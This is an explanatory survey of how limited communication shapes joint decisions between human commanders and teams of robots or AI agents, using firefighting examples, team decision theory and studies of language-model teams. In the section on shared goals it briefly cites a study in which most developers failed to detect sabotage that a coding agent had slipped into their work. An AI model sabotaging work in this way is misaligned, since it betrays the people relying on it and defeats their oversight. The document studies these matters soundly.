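# Human commanders with a global view and agents with a local view: how limited communication shapes joint decisions

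## What does each side know, and why can it not all be shared?

When a person directs a team of robots or software agents, that person, the commander, has authority over the team's decisions and a rough picture of the whole situation. Researchers also use the terms supervisor, operator and incident commander. Each agent is a robot or program that acts for the team on information it gathers itself, so it has detailed information about its own surroundings. Good decisions often depend on both kinds of information, but the commander and agents rarely manage to exchange all of it, so the team acts without using some of what it knows.

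Suppose an incident commander, the officer in charge at an emergency, uses a city map to direct six fire engines, each run by a software agent. The agent on Engine 4 knows how hot its street is, what pressure its hydrant gives and how far the fire has spread into the building in front of it, but it knows nothing about the next street. The commander's map marks burning buildings across the city with red squares but doesn't show hydrant pressures. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) simulated a similar set-up, with one commander, six fire-engine agents, up to ten buildings that could catch fire, and flames that spread to neighbouring buildings if nobody stopped them. The hydrants and red squares are added here for illustration.

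The commander's picture is the *global view* and the agent's is the *local view*. The global view is broader, but the local view is more detailed and more recent. Engine 4's pressure reading is a second old, while a red square is as old as the last report from that street, which may be ten minutes. The global view is also more abstract. A red square records the conclusion that a building is burning but omits the readings behind it, so the commander can't learn from more red squares that the fire has not yet got below the roof.

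Let s(t) be the complete state of the city at time t. The agent on street i has lᵢ(s(t)), which is only what it can sense on that street. The commander has g(s(t − d)), a summary of all the streets that is d minutes old. Nobody can work out either view from the other, because the summary leaves out local detail and each agent senses only one street. Even all six local views together would not give the global view, because the commander's map also covers streets where there is no engine.

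The commander also knows things that are not on any map. For example, the commander may know that the hospital cannot evacuate before evening, and be willing to give up three warehouses to save it. The agents detect the burning warehouses but have no record of the hospital's difficulty. This is called *information asymmetry* because each side knows something relevant that the other does not. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues describe it in *The Future of Disaster Response*, a 2005 paper on a fire-response prototype called DEFACTO. Each agent gets only local information, while people make some coordination decisions better because of their "access to important global knowledge". They add that people must keep certain decisions for moral or political reasons, which a fire engine's sensors do not detect.

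Fires fought by human crews, rather than agents, show how dangerous it can be when two local views are not combined. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Improving Firefighter Communications* (1999) describes an arson fire in a Seattle warehouse where four firefighters died in a collapse. Crews on the upper level had found very little fire, crews on the lower level had found a large area fully alight, and neither group reported what it found. The discrepancy would have alerted the commander to reconsider the plan of attack. The upper crews' finding was unremarkable by itself and mattered only because of what the lower crews had seen, which the upper crews could not know. Under a rule of "report whatever is important", senders therefore have to guess what the receiver already knows, so judging how useful a message will be is a problem in itself.

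### The channel, the clock and the person

Three separate limits prevent everyone from sharing everything they know. The *channel* limits how much information gets through, because bandwidth and range are limited and some messages are lost. The *clock* limits how long an exchange can take, because people have to write, read and answer messages while the fire spreads. The *person* is the third limit, because one commander can attend to and remember only so much.

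People notice the limits of the communication channel first. In 1988, five firefighters died in a fire in Hackensack, New Jersey, where the fire department was using a single radio frequency. Trapped men called for help many times, but other traffic on the frequency drowned them out.

Even if the six engines had a perfect radio, with unlimited capacity and no dead spots, the commander would still have to read their reports. An adult reads English prose at about 238 words a minute, a figure used in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers who supervise several coding agents at once. If each engine sends a forty-word report every minute, the commander has 240 words to read and no time for anything else. Something like this happened in Memphis, at a high-rise fire that killed two firefighters. The fire department had separate channels for dispatch and the fireground,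 the usual remedy for the problem in Hackensack, but the commander could not follow both while running the operation and missed a trapped firefighter's calls.

Robot teams have run into the same problem. In the Subterranean Challenge, a competition organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams of robots mapped underground courses and searched them for objects. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that the rules allowed each team one "Human Supervisor", who worked outside the entrance and was the only person allowed to communicate with the robots during a run. Communication was a serious obstacle underground. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024) counts low bandwidth and limited range among the biggest challenges of search and rescue, and *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023)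 describes how Team MARBLE built robots that carried on alone when they lost contact. But even near the entrance, where a link was available, a single supervisor with a large mixed team of robots became a bottleneck because the mental workload was excessive, according to *NeBula* (2021), an account of Team CoSTAR's system. This is one competitor's experience and not a controlled measurement, but it is about as direct as the evidence gets for real robots when communication is not the limit.

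Even with perfect attention and a perfect radio, a commander needs time to decide. In one set of RIAACT experiments, the fires got out of control after 8.7 seconds, and Schurr and colleagues assumed in their model that a human decision takes three seconds on average. A commander deciding for six fire engines one after another would therefore need about 18 seconds. These numbers are modelling assumptions, but *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) describes real military settings that sometimes require a response within a few seconds or less.

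If the clock stopped instead, so that the fires burned but never spread, the commander could read every report that arrived, but an engine behind a concrete wall with no signal still could not send one. An ordinary human commander would also still have to compare the reports, because any two could contradict each other like the ones in Seattle. Reports from six engines make fifteen pairs, and reports from twelve would make sixty-six.

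In practice, the limits on time, bandwidth and attention overlap. A person who reads slowly takes longer to handle each message, and a crowded channel forces people to repeat themselves, which uses up attention. It therefore helps to define a single *communication cost* as whatever a message uses up in time, bandwidth or attention, measured in the same units as the team's results, such as buildings lost.

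### Situation awareness and adjustable autonomy

A commander can receive a great deal of data and still not understand what is going on. Researchers call a person's grasp of events *situation awareness*, and the standard definition, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe these as perceiving the elements of the environment (level 1), comprehending their meaning (level 2) and projecting them into the near future (level 3). At the fire, level 1 is noticing that the pressure at Engine 4's hydrant has halved. Level 2 is realising that Engine 4 can no longer hold the north wall. Level 3 is foreseeing that the fire will cross the alley and reach the hospital. The agent supplies the pressure reading, but only the map shows that there is a hospital across the alley. A commander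 who received every raw reading from all six engines would have plenty of level 1 information but might never reach level 3, which is one reason people argue about what the commander's display should show.

When information cannot be shared, the decision can sometimes be passed to the side that has it. *Adjustable autonomy* means that the right to make a decision can pass between human and agent during the task. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) developed the idea in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, which first appeared in 2002, with software assistants that served their own research group for more than six months. Each researcher had an assistant, called Friday, which handled meetings its user might be late for, among other jobs. Friday often had a poor estimate of where the user was and what the user intended. The user knew both, but constant questions are a nuisance and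 people do not always answer them. So Friday could ask, wait a while, tell the other assistants that the meeting would start late (which allowed more time for an answer), and make the decision itself if no answer came.

The same arrangement would suit the fire. The commander would assign the engines while there is time, and the agents would take over when no instruction arrives. A bad handover would do more harm there than in an office, where it leaves a few people waiting around a table.

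### Both sides want the same result

The commander and the six agents all want to save the city. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 empirical studies, defines human-agent teaming as collaboration in which humans and agents pursue shared goals, divide responsibilities and coordinate as they go. The principal-agent problem in economics is different because the party doing the work has its own aims and may slant its reports to suit them. Engine 4 has no reason to exaggerate its fire to get more water than it needs, so the commander need not suspect a lie. Its report may still be mistaken, and the difficulty is getting the right report to the commander in time.

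Missing information and differing aims can look alike from the outside. A fire engine that drives past the hospital to a burning warehouse seems to have the wrong goal, but it may only lack the commander's priorities. A fair test is whether the disagreement would disappear if each side knew everything the other knows. If it would, better communication can resolve it, which is one reason to tell agents the intent behind an order, meaning the result wanted and the reason for it. If it would not, the aims differ and the commander can no longer take reports on trust. Reporting rules designed for loyal agents do not protect against sabotage. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted into their work.

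### Where the question came from

A commander cannot process all the information from a modern battlefield alone. Madison and colleagues describe how staffs process it and make recommendations, and "common operating pictures" display the same data to several headquarters. These methods fail when communication breaks down. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, scattered Marine units, ground forces and aircraft relied on radio without face-to-face briefings, and in the confusion an American A-10 attacked a Marine unit.

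Engineers reached a similar question through supervisory control, the study of people who oversee machines that do much of the work themselves. By the early 2000s the two lines of work had met. In work that first appeared in 2003, Wilkins and colleagues built monitoring assistants for Army small-unit operations, with hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles, and for a handful of cooperating ground and air robots. They expected cheap sensors and fast networks to make the commander's job harder by delivering more data than a person could handle.

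Researchers could test such ideas in simulations of disaster response. The DEFACTO group used a scenario that worried the Los Angeles fire department, in which a shoulder-fired missile brings down an airliner near the airport and fires break out in many places at once. Three years later, in RIAACT, Schurr and colleagues stated the problem in close to its present form. They wrote that the human may have a global perspective, but it may be impossible to give that person a timely and accurate local perspective of each agent.

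People who direct language-model agents now face this problem too, though the evidence so far comes largely from small studies of programmers. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at their own research organisation, part of Microsoft, and found that they most commonly ran three coding agents at once. The developers missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was working on which feature. The agents also lack information that the developer has, so the developer must decide what background to give each one before it starts.

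In this setting, the developer's reading speed limits sharing far more than the channel does, because the logs and code are already on the developer's screen. According to figures quoted by Long and colleagues, coding agents produce about 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an adult reads about 5.3. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read, and three agents writing without a pause would together write roughly 19 to 26 times as fast.

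Developers cope by not reading everything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, and concluded that they aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Like a red square on the fire map, a test result is quick to read and summarizes a lot, but it leaves out the detail. Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite research on patches that pass their tests but still do not work.

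## What is a message worth, and what does a team lose without it?

Developers who leave most of their agents' output unread are betting that the unread part would not have changed what they did next. Team decision theory offers a way to work out whether that is a good bet. One of its founding texts is *Team Decision Problems*, a 1955 discussion paper by the economists Radner and Marschak that was published in a statistics journal in 1962. In *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (1959), Radner described the central problem as choosing both what information each member should get and which rules should turn that information into decisions.

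A team in this theory has a payoff that all its members share, an information structure and a set of decision rules. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) describes the information structure as who knows what about the team and when. A decision rule specifies what a member will do in response to each thing it might see.

In the notation of *Information and Multi-Sensor Coordination* (2013), the world is in some state θ. Member i sees ηᵢ(θ) and uses the rule δᵢ to choose an action, aᵢ = δᵢ(ηᵢ(θ)). The team then receives the payoff L(θ, a₁, …, aₙ). At the fire, the commander's η is the global view and each agent's η is its local view. The best rules δᵢ are those that together give the highest expected payoff over the possible states of the world.

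A message changes what somebody sees before acting. Its value is therefore:

value of a message = expected payoff with it − expected payoff without it − its cost

With or without a message, the team uses the best rules it can for the information it has. A message that would not change anybody's action has negative value, because somebody still has to send and read it.

### The faulty pump

A made-up example shows how to calculate what a message is worth. There are people in one of two buildings, each equally likely, and only the commander knows which. The crew, which is the agent in this example, has a pump with a 0.2 chance of being faulty, and only the crew knows whether it is. At the right building, attacking the fire directly scores 10 with a good pump and 0 with a faulty one, while calling a second engine scores 6 either way. Going to the wrong building scores 0. Orders reduce the score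 by the same amount in every arrangement, so the comparison leaves them out.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The crew decides alone and guesses the building | 0.5 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6) | 4.6 |
| The commander decides alone and orders a direct attack | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |
| The commander has both facts at no cost | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 | 9.2 |
| The crew always reports on its pump, at a cost of 2 | 9.2 − 2 | 7.2 |
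| The crew reports only a faulty pump, at a cost of 2 | 9.2 − 0.2 × 2 | 8.8 |
| The commander names the building and the crew picks the method | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 | 9.2 |

News of the pump raises the commander's result from 8 to 9.2, a gain of 1.2. A routine report subtracts 2, so the team would do better if the crew stayed silent and the commander ordered a direct attack.

The crew could instead report only when the pump is faulty. Under this rule, called *report by exception*, an agent stays silent unless something departs from what the commander expects. The commander learns just as much as from routine reports, because silence now means that the pump works, but the crew sends only a fifth as many. Reporting would then be worthwhile even if each report reduced the team's payoff by 5.

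Silence has that meaning only if both sides have agreed on it. Suppose the crew reports only faults, while the commander takes silence as a bad sign and calls the second engine. The team then scores 6 every time, minus an average of 0.4 for sending reports. The resulting 5.6 is well below what the commander could achieve with no reports. This is why, in the theory, the members' rules are chosen together. The scheme also depends on the report getting through, since the commander will take the silence left by a lost message to mean that the pump works.

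The value of a fact depends on what the receiver already knows. A team with neither fact picks a building at random and attacks directly, for an expected value of 4. Knowing about the pump raises this to 4.6, a gain of 0.6. For a team that already knows which building to pick, the same fact is worth 1.2. The two crews' findings at the Seattle warehouse fire were also worth more combined than separately.

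The value of a report also depends on p, the chance that the pump is faulty. When p is below 0.4, a commander without a report should order a direct attack, and a report is worth 6p before its cost. When p is above 0.4, the commander should call the second engine, and a report is worth 4(1 − p). The value peaks at 2.4 when p is 0.4, where the two orders are equally good on average, and falls to zero when the pump is certain to work or certain to fail. A routine report with a cost of 2 is worth sending only when p is between one third and one half.

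Waiting for a report can also reduce the payoff. Marschak and Radner analysed the trade-off between timely and complete information, according to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026). In the pump example, suppose the fire grows while the commander waits and every payoff shrinks by the same fraction. If that fraction is more than 13%, the commander should order the attack without waiting, because 9.2 less 13% is about 8, the expected payoff from attacking immediately.

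The last arrangement in the table needs no report from the crew. The commander chooses the building and the crew chooses the method, each using the fact it has. This works until the choice of method depends on something only the commander knows. Say the second engine would be worth 10 at another fire. A crew with a faulty pump still calls it, which gains 6 at this fire but loses 10 at the other, so the expected result drops to 8 + 0.2 × (6 − 10) = 7.2. If the commander adds "no second engine" to the order, the result returns to 8, the best available in that situation.

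### When one decision follows another

The pump example ends after one decision. At a longer fire, the engines act, the fire spreads or shrinks, new readings arrive and everybody acts again. The usual model for this is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defined it. The work first appeared in 2000, and a fuller journal version followed in 2002.

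A Dec-POMDP has the following parts:

- a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions for each agent;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and what all the agents do;
- a reward that the whole team shares, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions;
- the observations each agent can make, with their probabilities;
- a number of time steps.

An agent's *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations the agent might have had. The aim is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward. A commander is one more agent in the model, who observes the map and acts by giving orders, although no designer can program a person's policy.

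The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose two agents each read "hot" or "cool" at every step and then choose between two actions. Over three steps, an agent can face 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different histories, so it has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible policies, and the two agents have about 268 million possible pairs of policies. With a fourth step, there are about 10¹⁸ pairs.

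A single planner who receives every reading also has an enormous number of possible policies, but after any history, the planner can work out the best actions from that point on without deciding what to do after other histories. An agent in a team cannot do this, because its best action depends on what its teammates do, and their actions depend on readings it has not seen. The team's actions after all possible histories therefore have to be chosen together.

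Bernstein and colleagues proved that this makes the problem harder. With two or more agents, deciding whether any set of policies can reach a given total reward is *NEXP-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could guess an answer and then check it. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. For a single planner with incomplete information, the same question is *PSPACE-complete*, and exact methods need only exponential time. With three or more agents, the decentralised problem stays NEXP-complete even if their combined observations reveal the whole state.

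The proof resembles questioning two witnesses in separate rooms. In one example, a floor is about a million squares wide and a million long, with rules about which tiles may lie side by side. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile. They lose if they name different tiles for the same square, tiles that clash for neighbouring squares, or the wrong tile for the corner. To be certain of never losing, both agents need the same complete plan for a floor that follows the rules, and deciding whether such a plan exists is NEXP-complete. The game takes only about 80 steps, because the environment picks the squares one binary digit at a time. If the agents could talk after seeing their squares, they would only need to agree on two tiles that follow the rules.

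In general, a team that can communicate everything without penalty can plan as if it were a single agent. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) adds messages to the model. At each step the agents observe, send messages, update their beliefs and act, and the team's reward includes a penalty for sending messages. If there is no penalty and messages always arrive at once, an agent may as well broadcast everything it sees, since its teammates can ignore what they do not need. All the agents then have the same history. One planner could choose all the actions, or each agent could run the same calculation and reach the same answer, so the problem drops from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. If the pooled observations also reveal the whole state, the problem is solvable in polynomial time.

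Communication is far from free for a commander who has to read every report, and teams of software agents can also communicate too much. Pynadath and Tambe used their model to examine STEAM, a system that weighs the burden of messages before sending them, and found that it still tended to send unnecessary ones in many kinds of task. They also examined joint intentions theory, which requires teammates to establish shared beliefs at key moments but does not account for the burden of doing so.

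The hardness results concern the worst cases, and some team problems are much easier. Radner showed that linear rules are optimal for a one-off decision when all the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and the cost is quadratic, as *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts. Without such restrictions, even the one-off problem is NP-hard. The hardness results also concern finding the best rules, which may still be easy to follow. A crew can report a faulty pump without solving a Dec-POMDP, so designers usually settle for sensible rules and test them.

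### Measured losses in teams of AI agents

The calculations so far assume that a team makes the best use of what it knows. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (October 2026) measured how far teams of language models fall short of that. They drew problems from 12 collections of legal, financial, medical and software material. For nearly every problem, they identified a minimal set of key facts that together settle the decision but leave it open if any one is missing. For code repairs, which can succeed in many ways, they used a looser test.

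Eight language models then each tried the same problems under three conditions. In the *lone-model* condition, one model received all the key facts and decided. In the *split-facts* condition, each member of a team received one key fact, and a coordinator questioned the members one at a time before deciding. In the *split-documents* condition, members received contracts, company filings, papers or code containing their facts, and had to find the facts before passing them on.

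Averaged over the 12 collections, the success rate was about 63% for the lone model, 41% with split facts and 21% with split documents. Park and colleagues call the first drop, of 22.9 percentage points, the communication gap, and the further drop of 19.9 points the retrieval gap. Some of the failures were badly formatted replies, but these explain little of the gaps. Counting only attempts that produced a valid answer narrows the communication gap on the legal problems from 25.5 points to 20.5.

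The loss varied widely around the average, depending on the model and the task. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, lost little when its team split the facts about commercial contracts (97% to 93%) or biomedical papers (93% to 89%). Its score fell from 84% to 44% on questions about software, and from 72% to 19% on code repairs, although there were only 12 repair tasks. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts, which inflates its score when working alone. Even so, the results show that a capable model can share facts well in one kind of work and badly in another.

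Finding the relevant fact is hard for a model working alone, too. On the biomedical problems, a lone GPT-5.5 scored 93% when given the key facts and 31% when it had to read all of the team's source material itself. So part of the retrieval gap comes from the difficulty of recognising what matters. Engine 4 would have the same difficulty if its sensors produced hundreds of readings and only the hydrant pressure affected the plan.

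Extra messages can do harm, even though in theory a team can always ignore what it does not need. Park and colleagues tested this on 44 tax problems in which some team members held no key fact but had still received source documents. With everyone's messages in the record, the team succeeded 21% of the time. The record already contained the useful facts, but the success rate rose to 69% when the researchers deleted the messages from members without a key fact and had the model decide again.

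The coordinator's questions also caused trouble. In some financial problems, one member held nearly all the facts, but the coordinator asked about only some of them and got an answer limited to those. When one member held most of the facts, teams whose members took turns responding to the whole problem did 31 points better than teams with a coordinator, compared with 18 points better when each member held one fact. A human commander could make the same mistake, because asking a precise question requires some idea of what the agent knows.

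TeamGym has no running clock, but *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, June 2026) does. It is based on the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, in which one player can see and handle a bomb but has no instructions, and the other has the manual but cannot see the bomb. Five models each played with a copy of themselves on ten bombs with three or four puzzles apiece, and the countdown continued as they wrote. None of the model pairs defused a bomb, while ten pairs of people defused an average of 2.8 out of ten.

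The comparison with people is rough because people spoke while the models exchanged text. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which could take about a minute per turn, and newer models may well do better. Comparing versions of the game played by the same models is more useful.

On simpler bombs with one puzzle and a paused clock, a single model with both the bomb and the manual succeeded 25.1% of the time, against 20.9% for all pairs, including those made up of different models. Models paired with copies of themselves succeeded 24.4% of the time, so splitting the information lowered their success rate by less than one percentage point on average. A running clock lowered these same pairs' success rate much more, to 9.5%. Most of the failures on these simple bombs came from weaknesses that a model also showed when it had all the information.

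The small average difference combines puzzles on which pairs did worse with puzzles on which they did better. On a puzzle that depends on identifying unusual symbols, pairs succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 42% for a single model that could see everything. Partners had no agreed names for the symbols, and what one model called a smiley face another called a magnet. On a puzzle that requires remembering earlier stages, pairs succeeded 35% of the time and single models 24%. The pairs' messages gave them a written record of what had happened, which the single models did not have.

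### What human groups leave unsaid

People also fail to share important facts, even when they are in the same room and have time to talk. Psychologists study this with *hidden profiles*, a design from experiments by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985. In a hidden profile, the facts that everybody knows favour the worse option, and the facts that favour the better one are scattered among the group's members.

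Suppose three officers must choose between a northern and a southern route. All three know the same two advantages of the northern route, and each knows a different advantage of the southern one. Each officer therefore knows two advantages of the north and one of the south, but together they know three advantages of the south and two of the north.

An open discussion may not correct the mistake. If each officer has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know has a 66% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. The officers then keep returning to what they all knew already. Park and colleagues cite the 1985 experiments and a later review of 25 years of such studies as evidence that groups often struggle to identify and combine what their members know privately.

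In a hidden profile, every member can reach a confident answer alone, but that answer is wrong. Members therefore have less reason to ask for more information than in the TeamGym problems, where nobody has enough to decide alone. A commander whose map clearly favours one plan, for example, has no obvious reason to ask the agents for objections.

No experiment described so far in this section put a human commander in charge of AI agents. Park and colleagues state that they did not evaluate mixed teams and that their limits on message length do not model human attention. A person could not read a long record in moments, as their coordinator could, so a mixed team might lose more. But it might lose less if the commander noticed that a report made no sense.

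Some findings should carry over better than others to teams of humans and agents. An agent that overlooks the important line in a document does so before a person is involved, so it would probably overlook it in a mixed team too. A commander who fails to mention the hospital because everyone seems to agree also makes that mistake before the agents can do anything about it. Results that depend on how two partners understand each other are less likely to transfer, because models in GPTNT did better with some partners than with others, and a person is a different kind of partner from a model.

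### Why a short message can be enough

A team can close the communication gap without sharing everything its members know. In the pump example, the crew may have readings for pressure, temperature and engine speed, but the commander's order depends only on whether the pump works. The crew therefore needs to send only one *bit*, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, August 2026) models two parties who share a goal and each observe part of a situation. They exchange messages, and then someone chooses an action. A protocol is the set of rules for who sends what.

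One of their examples, translated here from numbers to floors, shows how large the saving can be. Two crews are in a tall building, and the commander knows they are either on the same floor or one floor apart, but needs to know which. In a building with 64 floors, it takes six bits to report a floor number, or twelve for both crews. But each crew can instead report whether its floor number is odd or even, which takes only two bits in total, however tall the building is. If the answers match, the crews are on the same floor.

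Exchanging opinions would work much less well for the crews. With the example's probabilities, a crew on any floor except the top or bottom thinks the other crew is slightly more likely to be on a different floor than on the same one. Two such crews would both say "different" and agree at once, although they might well be on the same floor. If they kept exchanging their best guesses until another round could not change the answer, the number of rounds would grow with the height of the building. Agreement between a commander and an agent is therefore weak evidence that they have shared the information that matters.

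Suppose some short protocol reaches a certain expected payoff with C bits, but nobody knows what it is. Bedaywi and colleagues give a general method for finding a protocol with nearly the same payoff, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The number of bits used by the protocol it finds depends on C and on how close the payoff must be, but not on how many different things each side could observe.

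The method sorts each side's observations into groups, chosen so that replacing each observation with its group barely changes the expected payoff of any short exchange. Each side then reports only its observation's group, as the crews do when they say "odd" or "even". The messages stay short because the number of groups does not grow with the number of observations.

A protocol found quickly may still use a number of bits that grows exponentially with C. Unless P equals NP, no fast method that has to find a perfect protocol can avoid this in every case. In the worst case, such a method needs at least 2^(C−2) bits, so a problem that ten well-chosen bits could solve might take 256. The method also needs a complete list of possible observations, their probabilities and the payoff of every action, which is realistic for a small, well-understood task but not for a burning city. The result is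 mathematical, and nobody has yet tested it on commanders.

TeamGym offers some evidence that short messages can help a team substantially. On two sets of legal problems, Park and colleagues varied how much each member of a GPT-5.5 team could write in one message. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens (roughly 25 to 100 words) increased the success rate from 55% to 79%. Doubling it to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

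## How much can one person follow?

Even a one-bit report takes some of the commander's time, because the commander has to notice it, remember what that agent was doing and decide how to respond. With enough agents, this work fills all of the commander's time, and robotics researchers have a simple formula for estimating that number of agents.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. A robot's *neglect time* is how long it keeps working acceptably after its operator stops paying attention to it. Its *interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. They call the number of robots that one person can run the *fan-out*:

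fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a fire engine can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the commander's attention. The fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. While Engine 1 works alone, the commander can spend 15 seconds on each of four other engines and get back to Engine 1 just as it needs help again. With a sixth engine, one would always be idle.

By the formula, one person can manage more robots if the robots are more independent or quicker to deal with, but improving one of these can make the other worse. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take more time than its independence saves. The same can happen with a coding agent. One that works alone for an hour and then needs 15 minutes of review has a fan-out of five, and so does one that works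 for four hours and then needs an hour of review. Trust matters too, because operators who doubt a robot's abilities check on it sooner than they need to.

Interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and turning the plan into commands. The first two steps take longer in a bigger team. Suppose the commander needs 10 seconds for each engine that asks for help, plus one second for every engine on the map. With five engines, interaction takes 15 seconds, as before. If the engines were ten times as independent, their neglect time would be 600 seconds. The fan-out would then rise to 41 if interaction still took 15 seconds, but because interaction time grows with the team, the commander could manage only 20. Olsen and Goodrich think that understanding each robot's situation will probably limit fan-out most, however capable the robots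 become.

### Waiting for the commander

In the example, each engine takes up 20% of the commander's time, so five engines keep the commander busy every second, and the schedule works only if they need help one after another. If all five need help at once, the last one waits a minute. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people's performance dropped significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the limit is three engines.

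Cummings and Mitchell add waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another robot or has not noticed that it needs help. If an engine spends an average of 5 seconds in the queue and 10 seconds unnoticed, the fan-out falls from five to three (60 ÷ 30 + 1). The formula counts some seconds twice, since one engine queues while the commander is helping another. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

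They measured these waits in a simulation where each of 12 people supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The participants were students and military personnel, and each used one of four versions of the software, with three people per version. The most basic version listed the drones' schedules in a table, and the next showed them as a timeline. A third version also pointed out upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

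Lost situation awareness caused far more delay than queues did. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while problems the operator did not notice lasted an average of 264 seconds. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed when a drone needed help and the operator was not working on anything else. Some people forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a danger area.

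Adding the waits to the formula reduced the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest for the most automated version, which should have left operators with the least to do. Operators using the version that suggested schedule changes did badly when the mission changed often, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak. The difference between waits caused by queueing and waits caused by not noticing is much larger, but it comes from the same 12 people and a simulation that ran several times faster than a real mission.

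### When the agents do better alone

A fire engine might do better to choose a fire itself than to wait for the human commander. Schurr and colleagues modelled this choice in their 2005 paper on DEFACTO. In their model, the human makes better but later decisions than the agents, and can effectively control only some of the team. As the team grows, the number of agents under effective control levels off at a maximum, B.

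In a simplified example lasting ten time steps, an engine that follows its own agent's choices earns one point per step. An engine under the commander's control earns two points per step, but the commander takes two steps to get started and can control at most six engines.

| Engines in the team | Score if the agents decide | Score if the commander decides |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 |
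| 6 | 60 | 6 × 2 × 8 = 96 |
| 10 | 100 | 96 |
| 20 | 200 | 96 |

Each extra engine adds ten points to the agents' score. It adds 16 to the commander's score up to the sixth engine, and nothing after that. The agents therefore overtake the commander once there are enough engines, however good the commander is. The two scores are equal at 6 × 2 × 0.8 = 9.6 engines, which is the six-engine ceiling times the commander's advantage in quality times the share of time left after the delay. If the commander's decisions were worth four points instead of two, the commander would stay ahead until the team had about 19 engines. The full model also subtracts a point at every step for each unfinished task, which favours the agents further because they start sooner and use every engine.

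The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that every extra engine helps the autonomous team. But in a city with ten fires, the twentieth engine may have nothing useful to do, and Olsen and Goodrich warn that robots can also get in each other's way. The second is that engines beyond the ceiling achieve nothing once the commander takes over. If they kept working on their own, the commander could improve the work of six engines without losing the work of the rest.

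Schurr and colleagues also tested the idea with three volunteers, who assigned simulated fire engines to burning buildings using the flat map in DEFACTO's viewer. In one arrangement, the volunteer made every assignment. In another, each agent passed to the volunteer any task it could not perform immediately. In a third, the agents did this only after the whole team had failed to place the task. The researchers compared all three with a team of agents that worked alone. They used 4, 6 or 10 engines and averaged three 15-minute runs for each result. Each volunteer completed 27 runs, which took about nine hours including training.

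With four engines, teams that involved the volunteer did better than the agents alone. With ten, for two of the three volunteers, the agents alone saved more buildings than any arrangement that involved the volunteer. A different two of the three saved fewer buildings with six engines than with four when they shared the assignments with the agents. The agents alone improved each time the team grew.

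The model does not predict that drop, because in it an engine that the commander cannot control adds nothing but does no harm. Extra engines may have distracted the volunteers from the ones they were already directing. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) draws on earlier studies to build a model in which adding vehicles helps less and less and eventually lowers the whole team's performance. But this does not explain why DEFACTO's teams recovered with ten engines, and Schurr and colleagues left the cause for later research.

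Three volunteers are too few to settle the question. If chance alone decided whether each did better or worse with six engines than with four, there would be a 50% chance that at least two of the three did worse with six. Every run also began with the same fires, so the volunteers could learn the scenario from one run to the next. The experiment is most useful as a counterexample to an earlier study's conclusion that human involvement always helps a team of agents.

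### One commander and a hundred robots

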